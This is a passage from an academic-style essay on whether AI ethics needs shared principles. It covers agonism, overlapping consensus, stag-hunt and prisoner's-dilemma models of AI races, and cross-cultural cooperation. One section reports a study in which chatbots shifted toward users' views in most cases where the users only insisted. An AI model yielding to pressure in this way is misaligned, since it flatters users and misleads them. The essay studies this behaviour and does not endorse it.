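Mouffe argues that Rawls and Habermas both try to keep one area of politics free of value conflict. Rawls leaves religion and philosophies of life to the private sphere, so that citizens can agree on justice in public. Habermas separates questions about the good life, on which people may differ, from moral questions, which he thinks rational argument can settle for everyone. Habermas objected that Rawls's idea of a "reasonable" person already takes sides on disputed philosophical questions, and Rawls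 replied that Habermas's supposedly neutral procedure depends on views about which results are acceptable. Mouffe thinks both criticisms are right, and concludes that neither can keep value conflict out.

Habermas accepts that real discussions fall short of his ideal, but he treats the obstacles as practical ones. Mouffe considers them more fundamental. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that people can follow a procedure only if they already share habits of judgment, so no procedure is neutral between ways of life. She adds that somebody has to end a discussion, and doing so rules out other possibilities. She concludes that every consensus involves some exclusion and is "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", meaning that one arrangement of power dominates its alternatives for now.

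Mouffe argues that politics can take the form of agonism rather than antagonism. In agonism, opponents are adversaries who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. In antagonism, they are enemies who want to destroy each other. Adversaries need some common ground, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus". In the interview *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, she explains that citizens of a liberal democracy must agree on freedom and equality for all, but will always dispute what freedom and equality are and who counts as "all".

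Institutions should give that dispute an outlet by offering citizens real alternatives to choose between and giving losers a way to reopen the question. Otherwise, Mouffe warns, people lose interest in politics or gather around religious, moral or ethnic identities that democratic procedures cannot manage. She links the growth of far-right parties in Europe around 2000 to such disaffection, but does not test that explanation.

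Agonism changes the purpose of shared AI principles. A company, a trade union and a church may all sign a document that calls for fairness and then disagree about whether an automated hiring system is fair. Rudschies and colleagues would bring this disagreement into the open to resolve it. Mouffe would also bring it into the open, but would expect any settlement to be temporary and want the signatories to be able to challenge it.

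Mouffe's claim that every consensus excludes someone is open to doubt. Every decision rules out some options, but it need not exclude people. If all the groups affected agree that users should know when they are talking to a machine, they have ruled out secrecy but have not obviously excluded anyone. Mouffe would answer that every political "we" needs a "they", which is a general theory of politics that no single example could refute. AI ethics needs only the more modest claim that those who announce a consensus should find out who disagrees with it and answer for the decision to stop discussing it.

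### How AI systems can hide disagreement

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument from documents and parliaments to AI systems. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* concerns chatbots that agree too readily. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A chatbot may then express many different views across its millions of users while mostly repeating each user's own view, so each user meets little disagreement.

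For the paper, an Oxford team wrote 198 short conversations on health, finance, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each, a user states a view and asks for guidance, then insists on the view without adding evidence. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and, after the first answer, tells the chatbot to "just agree". The team ran all 198 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. Three annotators from outside the team judged whether the second answer moved towards the user's view, and whether any change responded to a new reason or only to pressure.

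They also gave each second answer a score from 0 to 1. To score above zero, the answer had to present its view as one among several and name the opposing view or evidence. It also had to either give reasons for keeping its position or change it at least partly for a new reason.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer moved towards the user | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that rested on a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
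| Changes that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models scored highest on disputed facts and lowest on relationships, where there is less outside evidence to hold on to.

The first row is the most informative. The low figures in the second row are largely a product of the design, because the users never supplied a new reason and a model could change its mind on principle only by thinking of one itself. The annotators also had to count ambiguous changes as giving in, which makes the rates of principled change more like lower bounds, though the paper describes them as upper bounds. In a third of the conversations the user's view was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a fault. Even so, a shift in roughly three quarters of cases is a lot when the users did nothing but insist. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, so newer models may behave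 differently.

The team also recognises the problem that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason. In the pilot, annotators agreed only moderately on this (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the team tightened the rules before the main study. One new rule required a quotation from the answer to support any verdict of "principled". The team admits that this could count deference to oral or indigenous traditions as mere surrender, and suggests reporting scores under several standards of evidence instead of one.

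*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) examines an earlier stage, when developers choose the categories a system will use. Mushkani calls the danger "ontological flattening", where an ontology is the set of things and properties a system can represent. Flattening occurs when a concept has disputed or local meanings, developers reduce it to a fixed category or measure, the record of disagreement or context disappears, and the people affected cannot get the category changed. Mushkani considers simplification harmless if developers document it, keep the dissent and allow revision.

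The paper combines a review of earlier literature with 11 expert interviews, which Mushkani used to refine the concepts, and three studies of AI and public space:

- In the first, 30 community organisations helped to produce 634 concepts for good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and inclusivity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of generated images. Researchers used majority votes on these to train an image generator. People preferred its images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons remained neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good, that the criteria pulled in different directions or that a picture could not settle the matter. Training on winners and losers discards that information.
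- The second used interviews with 28 people and ratings of 60 locations on 20 streets to train a model, which then scored about 45,000 street images for inclusivity. Participants had connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging as well as access, but the model could shift it towards how a street looks.
- In the third, 12 people described 100 urban scenes on 30 dimensions, and Mushkani compared their answers with those of seven AI models. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. On some dimensions the participants agreed with one another less than chance would predict, so there was no stable right answer for the models to match.

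These cases show how flattening can happen, but not how common it is or whether it harms anyone. Mushkani wrote or co-wrote all three studies, chose them partly for their relevance to the theme, and presents them as illustrations. The first case is still useful for thinking about AI ethics principles, because the process lost information even though the participants came from the communities concerned. Inviting more groups to write a list does not help much if they cannot later challenge what its headings mean.

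### Decisions still have to be made

A moderator must either leave a post up or take it down, even if philosophers disagree about free expression and safety. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) explains why this is a problem for pluralist AI design. A system can keep several values separate and identify the options that no other option beats on every value. But when it acts, it must pick one of them, either by giving the values hidden weights, by choosing arbitrarily or by asking a person each time, which is impractical for millions of decisions. Spizzirri uses this point to argue against fixing an AI system's values in advance, but it is equally a problem for anyone who hopes to leave the conflict open.

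The pluralists reply that people can make decisions without agreeing. For Leibo and colleagues, courts and legislatures exist for this purpose. Mushkani recommends "provisional consensus", in which an institution decides, gives public reasons, records the dissent and sets out how people can get the decision revised. Mouffe would add that those who decide should take responsibility for the choice instead of claiming that reason required it.

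This is a good reply when the losing side will obey an institution's decisions. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that obedience sometimes takes force, and cite the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States. The reply is weaker for an AI system that people use in a hundred countries, because no court or legislature has authority over all of them.

### Some disagreement is error or prejudice

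One of the Oxford team's test users claims that vaccines cause autism. A chatbot that treated this claim as one reasonable view among several would mislead the user, and a hate speech project that gave a racist labeller's opinions special protection would defeat its own purpose.

None of these authors defends every minority view. Fazelpour and Fleisher would ask dissenters for their reasons and give less weight to those who have no evidence or argue badly. Mushkani would exclude positions that deny other people equal standing or legally protected rights, provided that the institution names the excluded claim, explains the decision and allows an appeal. In a later essay, *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe accepts that those who reject the basic consensus of pluralist democracy "cannot form part of the agonistic struggle", but she insists that such limits are political choices and that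 people should openly defend them as such.

Asking for reasons is the most useful of these tests because it admits a lone dissenter with good evidence and excludes popular prejudice. It works best on questions of fact. Leibo and colleagues question the line between fact and opinion, which makes it harder for them to explain why the vaccine claim is simply wrong. On questions of value, people may also disagree about what counts as a reason, and then someone has to judge by standards that others may reject.

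### Groups contain minorities of their own

Letting communities set their own norms can give power to whoever dominates those communities. Leibo and colleagues mention trade unions that enforce strike discipline and religious groups that set rules on attendance. If such a group customised an AI assistant, a member who wanted to break the strike or leave the faith might get only the answers the leaders want given.

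Fazelpour and Fleisher avoid part of this problem because they don't assume that everyone in a group shares a view, but their advice to work with community leaders and advocacy groups could bring it back, since leaders are seldom the dissenters. Mushkani asks developers to report results by subgroup and to publish minority reports where that is safe. Mouffe holds that political identities form through politics and can change, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust any leader who claims to speak for a community's fixed values.

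The best protection Leibo and colleagues offer such members is overlapping authority, which gives individual users and regulators a say alongside the community. But this protects a member who wants to leave only if every community must follow certain rules, such as letting members use a different assistant. Such a rule would be a shared principle, and it would have to hold even where a community's leaders reject it.

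## The case that coordination needs shared principles

Defenders of shared AI principles think that many protections, such as a member's freedom to leave a community, depend on everyone following the same rule. They can hold this view without believing that everyone has the same values. They argue that companies and governments face coordination problems, in which each party does better if its choice fits the others' choices. If the parties never settle on anything in common, they may all do worse by their own standards.

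### What separate rules cost

A small company that sells software for screening job applicants can find dozens of lists of AI ethics principles. If neither its customers nor its regulator has said which list they will judge it by, the company may work hard in good faith to follow the wrong one. It can also cynically pick whichever list suits it best, as Floridi and Cowls feared.

Conflicting laws burden companies more than conflicting lists of principles do, because companies cannot ignore laws. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, written before the European Union adopted its AI Act, warns that different national rules can force a firm to build several versions of one model and store its data in several ways. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. One product might combine a language model from Canada, video analysis from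 Japan and network analysis from France, and a conflict between any two countries' rules could keep it off the market.

Separate rules also put poorer states at a disadvantage. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that fragmentation favours the countries where the big AI developers operate and hurts those with little capacity to regulate. It wants minimum safeguards that bind companies everywhere, such as independent audits of high-risk systems. Cihon, Maas and Kemp explain in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) how this can happen. When many international bodies deal with one subject, each expects governments to send delegates and file reports, and a small ministry cannot keep up. Hundreds of environmental treaties have had this effect. Separate bodies can also work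 against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this.

Competition can also lead AI companies to cut safety testing, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. Testing takes time and money, and the market does not fully reward it, because buyers can seldom judge how safe an AI system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also compete to be first, but regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for them. The argument applies where being first matters at least moderately, and Askell and colleagues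 concede that it may matter less in AI than people assume, because latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes.

### Two regulators choosing a standard

Suppose two regulators must each choose a format, A or B, for companies to report accidents involving AI. The reports are useful only if both regulators can read them. Regulator 1 prefers A and Regulator 2 prefers B. In each cell below, Regulator 1's payoff comes first.

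| | Regulator 2 chooses A | Regulator 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Regulator 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test for AI models that is built from classic games, uses it to represent standard-setting. It is an equilibrium for both regulators to choose A, or for both to choose B, meaning that neither gains by switching alone. But if they cannot talk, neither knows which equilibrium to aim for. Both get nothing if each insists on its favourite or if each gives way to the other.

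In another equilibrium, both regulators randomise. Let Regulator 1 choose A with probability *p*. Regulator 2 then expects 2*p* from choosing A and 3(1 − *p*) from choosing B, and is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which requires *p* = 3/5. By the same reasoning, Regulator 2 chooses A with probability 2/5. They both choose A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 24% and both choose B with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 24%, so they match 48% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2.

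Both regulators do better under either shared standard than without one, because even the regulator that dislikes the standard gets 2. This is the strongest reply to pluralists who expect people to go on disagreeing, since the regulators gain from a common rule even while they disagree about which format is best.

The game does not determine whose rule both regulators should follow. A regulator that publicly commits first to its preferred rule gets 3, because the other then does better by following than by holding out. A government with a large staff and an early law will often commit first, and a poorer government may get 2 every time. The regulators could toss a coin in public, which gives each an average of 2.5, or use A for accident reports and B for audits. Both solutions require them to agree beforehand on how to choose.

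The payoffs also reflect only the two regulators' preferences. If neither format has a box for environmental damage, people who care about sustainability gain nothing when the regulators choose the same one, and they may find that format harder to change once two countries use it.

Another limit is that formats are much more specific than AI ethics principles, so two regulators can both endorse transparency and still demand incompatible reports. A shared principle might narrow the choice of format, but someone still has to write the standard.

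### Two developers choosing caution or speed

Now suppose two developers each choose between caution, which means testing a system thoroughly before release, and speed. Developer 1's payoff comes first.

| | Developer 2 is cautious | Developer 2 speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer 1 speeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to go after a hare alone. Both developers like mutual caution best, but a cautious developer gets nothing if its rival speeds ahead.

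Let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival being cautious. The average payoff is 4*p* for caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for speed. Caution is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. The threshold is above one-half because misplaced trust lowers the payoff by 2 (from 2 to 0), while misplaced suspicion lowers it by only 1 (from 4 to 3).

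Here a shared principle can help without changing anyone's payoffs. If each developer thinks the other is 50% likely to be cautious, speed has an expected payoff of 2.5 and caution 2. Both will choose speed and end up with 2, although they could have had 4. If a public commitment raises each estimate to 70%, caution has an expected payoff of 2.8 and speed 2.7, so both can slow down. The commitment has to be believable, which is easier if it names something others can observe.

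The numbers in the table are illustrative, but the comparison applies more generally. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the game: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain from mutual caution (the 4), a smaller loss from being cautious alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a cautious rival (the 3) and a worse result when everyone speeds (the 2).

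An experiment suggests that people watch their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. Unsafe development paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Among 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one, other things being equal. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

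Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They looked for an effect of rivals' choices only afterwards, so that finding needs a fresh test. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident may hurt everyone. Still, the effect of rivals' choices fits the stag hunt better than the idea that some people are simply reckless, because participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

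### When trust is not enough

If the payoff for speeding against a cautious rival rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner now captures most of the market, speeding is better whatever the rival does. It yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival speeds. In terms of *p*, caution is worth 4*p* and speeding 2 + 3*p*, so caution would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer has a reason to speed even though both would prefer mutual caution to mutual speeding. A shared principle without enforcement no longer suffices, because even a developer that fully trusts its rival does better by breaking the promise.

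Penalties can change this. If a developer that speeds faces an expected penalty of more than 1, caution becomes the best reply to caution, and the game is again a stag hunt, in which the developers still need to trust each other. If the expected penalty is more than 2, caution is best whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fines must exceed 2 and 4 respectively to have the same effects.

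Rivals can also punish each other if they meet again. Suppose each developer stays cautious until the other speeds, and then speeds forever. Breaking the agreement gains a developer 1 now but loses it 2 in every later round, so it is not worthwhile if the chance of another round is always above one-third. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the race more like a game played once, since a developer that wins decisively in the first round need not fear punishment in the second.

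They also cite two cases of industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's body, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose real sanctions. The two industries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic.

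Enforcement still needs agreement on what the principles require, because inspectors and rivals have to know what counts as a breach. "Let an outside team test every model before release" gives them much more to check than "be cautious" does.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

People disagree about whether real developers are in the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, and much depends on the answer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the second view in its headline, and *GT-HarmBench* also treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, because the technology is so dangerous that each state would prefer joint restraint to winning.

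Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how the answer can depend on the risk. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and more likely as the gap grows. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, where a firm in the lead is willing to pause for safety.

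- If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not.
- If it is intermediate, both are equilibria.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A shared principle helps most when the risk is moderate, because firms could then settle into either pattern and may need a way to know which to expect. A declaration alone will not restrain them when the risk is low, and self-interest may restrain them without one when it is high. However, these firms care only about profit, so a risk that is "low" for them could still be far too high for everyone else.

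Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore has a practical use, regardless of how many documents mention it.

The leading AI companies publicly tried this kind of agreement in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Such statements could make each company think it more likely that the others will be careful. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated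 slowdown.

Antitrust law may be another obstacle. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown, filed about a week later. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that a pause should be collective and that companies should be able to verify it, but that it might violate antitrust law. Companies may therefore be unable to provide the enforcement they need, which strengthens the case for government rules.

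### Misunderstanding across regions

Governments that want common rules also have to trust one another. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh et al., 2020) examines mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. It argues that misunderstanding contributes more to this mistrust, and deep disagreement about values less, than people usually suppose.

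One of their examples is China's 2017 plan for AI. By their account, the plan aimed for China to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but some English translations rendered this as "the world's primary" centre. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry. Another example is China's social credit system, which Western reports often present as a single score for every citizen. Several scholars describe it instead as a patchwork of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and corruption. Misreadings also occur in China, where accounts of Western views on privacy tend to cover only the United States and miss how far Europe differs from it.

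The stag hunt shows why such mistakes could do harm. A government that wrongly believes its rival is bent on dominance will put the chance that the rival shows restraint well below two-thirds and choose speed, which the rival will take as confirmation of its own fears. Better translations and more exchanges of researchers, both of which ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend, might be enough to end this mutual suspicion. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by speeding even when it understands the other perfectly.

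ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues do not measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding. They draw partly on a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, who may be unusually willing to cooperate. They also accept that some disagreements are deep, such as those over the individual's relationship to the state, and that power politics may block cooperation even where values do not.

Later evidence partly supports ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 American and 30 Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. It found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how systems work. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap, although ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had used it as an example of a difference that people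 oversimplify.

The two countries' documents also overlapped less on how to govern AI than on what its risks are. Documents from both countries mention dangerous chemicals, for example, but a Chinese state-linked institute tested for them as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while an American executive order called for assessing how far AI would help someone make a weapon. A good translation would make this difference clear but would not remove it. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and the American government has since rescinded the executive order.

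For ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, cooperation does not require agreement on everything. They think it is most important in two areas:

- **Military AI.** Automated targeting could violate human rights and the laws of war, and automated responses could escalate a conflict faster than people can judge what is happening. A country may gain an advantage by building such systems alone, but all countries may be less safe if everyone does.
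- **Systems that cross borders.** When developers build a system in one region and people use it in another, the two regions need some agreement about how it should behave.

Healthcare is their main example of an area where rules can differ. Cultures may weigh its trade-offs differently, so regional standards may be necessary. Even where countries need a common rule, they may be able to support it for different reasons. Philosophers and lawyers have developed this idea as overlapping consensus and incompletely theorised agreement.

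### Bryson's case for divergence

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, thinks differences between countries' rules have advantages. Bryson (2026) argues in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* that identical or highly centralised rules make it easier for an industry to gain control of its regulators, which is known as regulatory capture. A company that wants to weaken a single global rule has to win over only one body, rather than one in each jurisdiction. Jurisdictions with different rules can also specialise in the harms they police best or try new approaches. In a shorter statement, Bryson adds that the United Nations should spread good practice but never become a "weaponisable centralised enforcer".

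Bryson supports shared principles. She calls UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a global statement of principles, "excellent and highly legitimate", and wants national laws to comply with it. She also wants rules to be interoperable, so that companies can work across borders without needless difficulty. She objects to uniform regulation under central control, which few advocates of cooperation ask for. Brookings says outright that cooperation does not mean complete harmonisation, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes coalitions of governments, researchers and companies around particular problems, with compatible technology and shared baselines.

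Bryson's point about capture is plausible, but having many bodies can also favor powerful interests. Cihon and colleagues agree that a central body gives lobbyists a single target, but add that a powerful company or state can afford to send people to every meeting of every body, while smaller parties cannot. Divergence therefore protects the public only where the separate regulators have enough staff and money to resist industry pressure. For a country whose regulators lack these resources, IHRB's worry about fragmentation seems more pressing than Bryson's about capture, and Bryson herself wants smaller states to bargain together.

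The regulators' game can also show when divergence is the better choice. It gave both regulators 0 whenever they failed to match, which assumes that differing standards are worthless. Suppose instead that when they differ, each gets *m* from keeping its preferred standard, because that standard suits local needs or because both learn from the comparison. If *m* is below 2, either common standard is still stable. If *m* is above 2.5, both regulators do better by keeping their own standards than by taking turns. Between 2 and 2.5, taking turns would be better for both, but neither will accept the other's standard on any single issue unless the other is bound to do the same in return. Interoperability raises *m*, because if both accident formats use the same definitions, software can convert one into the other and the regulators lose little by keeping both.

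Bryson's argument therefore fits problems where each country mostly bears the results of its own rules, where nobody yet knows which rule works best, or where it is easy to translate between rules. Healthcare is a good candidate. The case for common rules is stronger where the differences between rules cause harm, as with accident reports that nobody abroad can read, or where one country's leniency puts others at risk. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict country acting alone may lose its developers and still suffer the accidents.

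The number of problems in that last group depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Bryson calls talk of AI as an existential threat "nonsense", and on that view a race between developers is mostly an ordinary product safety problem, which national liability laws can handle. But someone who thinks a single careless developer could cause a global disaster will not want each country to decide for itself whether to require caution.

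## The case for agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about what matters can still support the same rule. One government may back limits on automated weapons because it thinks a machine should never decide to kill, and another because it fears an accidental war. Several philosophers and lawyers think that a divided society can seldom hope for more than this kind of agreement, and that it is often enough. If they are right, regulators can have the common rules they need to coordinate even if people never agree on values.

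### Consensus and truce

John Rawls expected disagreement about religion and philosophy to last in any free society, because careful people reach different conclusions when the evidence is complex, the concepts are vague and their experiences differ. He nevertheless argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens could share principles of justice for their main political institutions. In an overlapping consensus, citizens endorse these principles for moral reasons that come from their own views of life. Religious citizens may support freedom of worship because they think forced faith is worthless, while followers of Kant may support it because they think people should govern their own lives.

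Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only as long as breaking it would hurt its own interests. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a group that grows stronger still keeps to the principles because it believes in them.

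The test for telling a truce from a consensus is therefore what would happen if the balance of power changed. The developers in the coordination games have only a truce, because they are cautious only while the payoffs favour it. Real-world agreements are harder to classify, since people keeping a truce and people who believe in the principles behave alike until power shifts. Rawls thought that a truce could grow into a consensus, as people who had accepted toleration reluctantly came to value it. So a self-interested pact between AI companies may be worth having even for someone who hopes for a consensus.

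### Endangered species and Thai Buddhists

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, asks for less agreement than Rawls does. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people often agree on a rule or a result without settling the theory behind it. For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some believe that humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant or animal will yield a medicine. A legislature can pass the law without deciding who is right.

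When people disagree on a particular issue, Rawls recommends moving to more abstract principles that they might share. Sunstein usually recommends the reverse, particularly for judges, who have to decide cases quickly and alongside colleagues with different philosophies. He thinks this also shows respect, because a judge who rules narrowly can decide against one side without declaring its deepest convictions false.

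Sunstein's term also covers situations where people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases, as when citizens accept a constitutional promise of equality but dispute what it requires. Most AI ethics principles are agreements of this sort, so they lack the main advantage Sunstein saw in narrow rulings, which is that people know what to do next.

The philosopher Charles Taylor extended Rawls's idea from one society to the world. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), he asked how civilisations with incompatible views of God and human nature could come to share norms of conduct without any of them imposing its views. One of his examples is a reform movement in Thai Buddhism whose members agree with Western defenders of human rights that a state should not coerce its citizens. The Western defenders often start from the dignity of the individual,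 while these Buddhists start from non-violence and the belief that all people must take responsibility for their own enlightenment.

Taylor separated the norm from both its justification and its legal form, so a society could protect people from torture without the Western idea that each person owns a set of rights. But he thought that parties who had agreed on norms should keep trying to understand one another's reasons, because an agreement between people who find each other baffling will be fragile when they have to revise it.

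### Fair principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's approach to AI. He argues that the people who choose an AI system's values should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and program it in.

He gives two reasons. The first is that no current moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth, since every major Western candidate either has implications that almost nobody accepts or leaves too many questions open. The second is that even someone who had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. The second is stronger because it would hold even if the first were wrong. A strict utilitarian could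 accept it and still believe that only happiness matters.

Gabriel compares three ways to find fair principles.

One approach Gabriel considers is to look for a global overlapping consensus, and his best candidate is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Gabriel also points to justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, only rule things out. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance on what to aim for, but fewer people and states accept them. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

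The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want humans to keep some control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under the most demanding version of this opposition to large gaps, AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned with human values.

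The third is social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Gabriel doubts that an AI system could do this continuously by adding up everyone's preferences, partly because those preferences are inconsistent and partly because Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a few mild conditions at once. He is more hopeful about letting people debate and vote on an AI system's most general rules. Such a vote can give the rules legitimacy because people have endorsed them.

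Gabriel suggests combining human rights, the veil of ignorance and voting, but they lead to different kinds of agreement. Nearly everyone might already accept human rights. The veil of ignorance yields principles that people would accept in a hypothetical situation, and a vote yields principles that most people accept, perhaps over the objections of the rest. Only the first kind of agreement is an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel says it may be premature to speak of one for AI.

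### What people choose behind the veil

Psychologists can hide from people how a choice will affect them, though they cannot make people forget their moral beliefs. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2023) hid this information from some participants in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group with three bots, which most participants thought were human. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who were already doing well. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before they learned their position, and others chose it afterwards.

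In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The researchers then gave people new positions and asked whether they would choose the same way again. Of the people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who first chose behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil did not make people more likely to repeat a choice of the largest harvest. When that choice would now hurt them, 29% of those who had made it behind the veil repeated it, compared with 33% of the others.

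This is encouraging for Rawls, who wanted principles that people would still support once they knew how they were affected. It gives less support to the idea that the veil can settle conflicts of values, because participants did not know how productive they would be but did know their religion, their politics and what they thought was fair. The experiment therefore reduced self-interest but not moral disagreement. The wording may also have mattered. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and did not mention disadvantage.

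### Fair treatment of claims

Gabriel's later work focuses on the people an AI system affects. Gabriel argued in 2022 that AI that shapes important public institutions must support citizens' rights and meet a standard of public justification, with particular attention to the worst-off.

Gabriel and Keeling (2024) ask whose interests an AI assistant should serve. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, they describe a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They write that an assistant should be loyal to its user, "but not too loyal". It can go wrong by favouring any of the four too much. For example, it might help a user harm other people, or make the user dependent on it because that profits the developer.

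In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel criticises two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that both give too little guidance when several parties want different things. For example, writing a harsh but accurate restaurant review would help the customer who asked for it and hurt the owner. More fundamentally, he objects that neither goal comes with a justification that the people affected could accept despite their different values. He proposes that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process for dealing with everyone's claims, and these principles may differ between settings.

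This improves on the 2020 paper in one respect, because a process for hearing claims has to include the restaurant owner, whom a list containing only "be helpful" leaves out. It also relies more on the process, so the argument is only as good as its account of what makes a process fair. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that the central requirement is impartial deliberation.

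### Present harms and long-term risks

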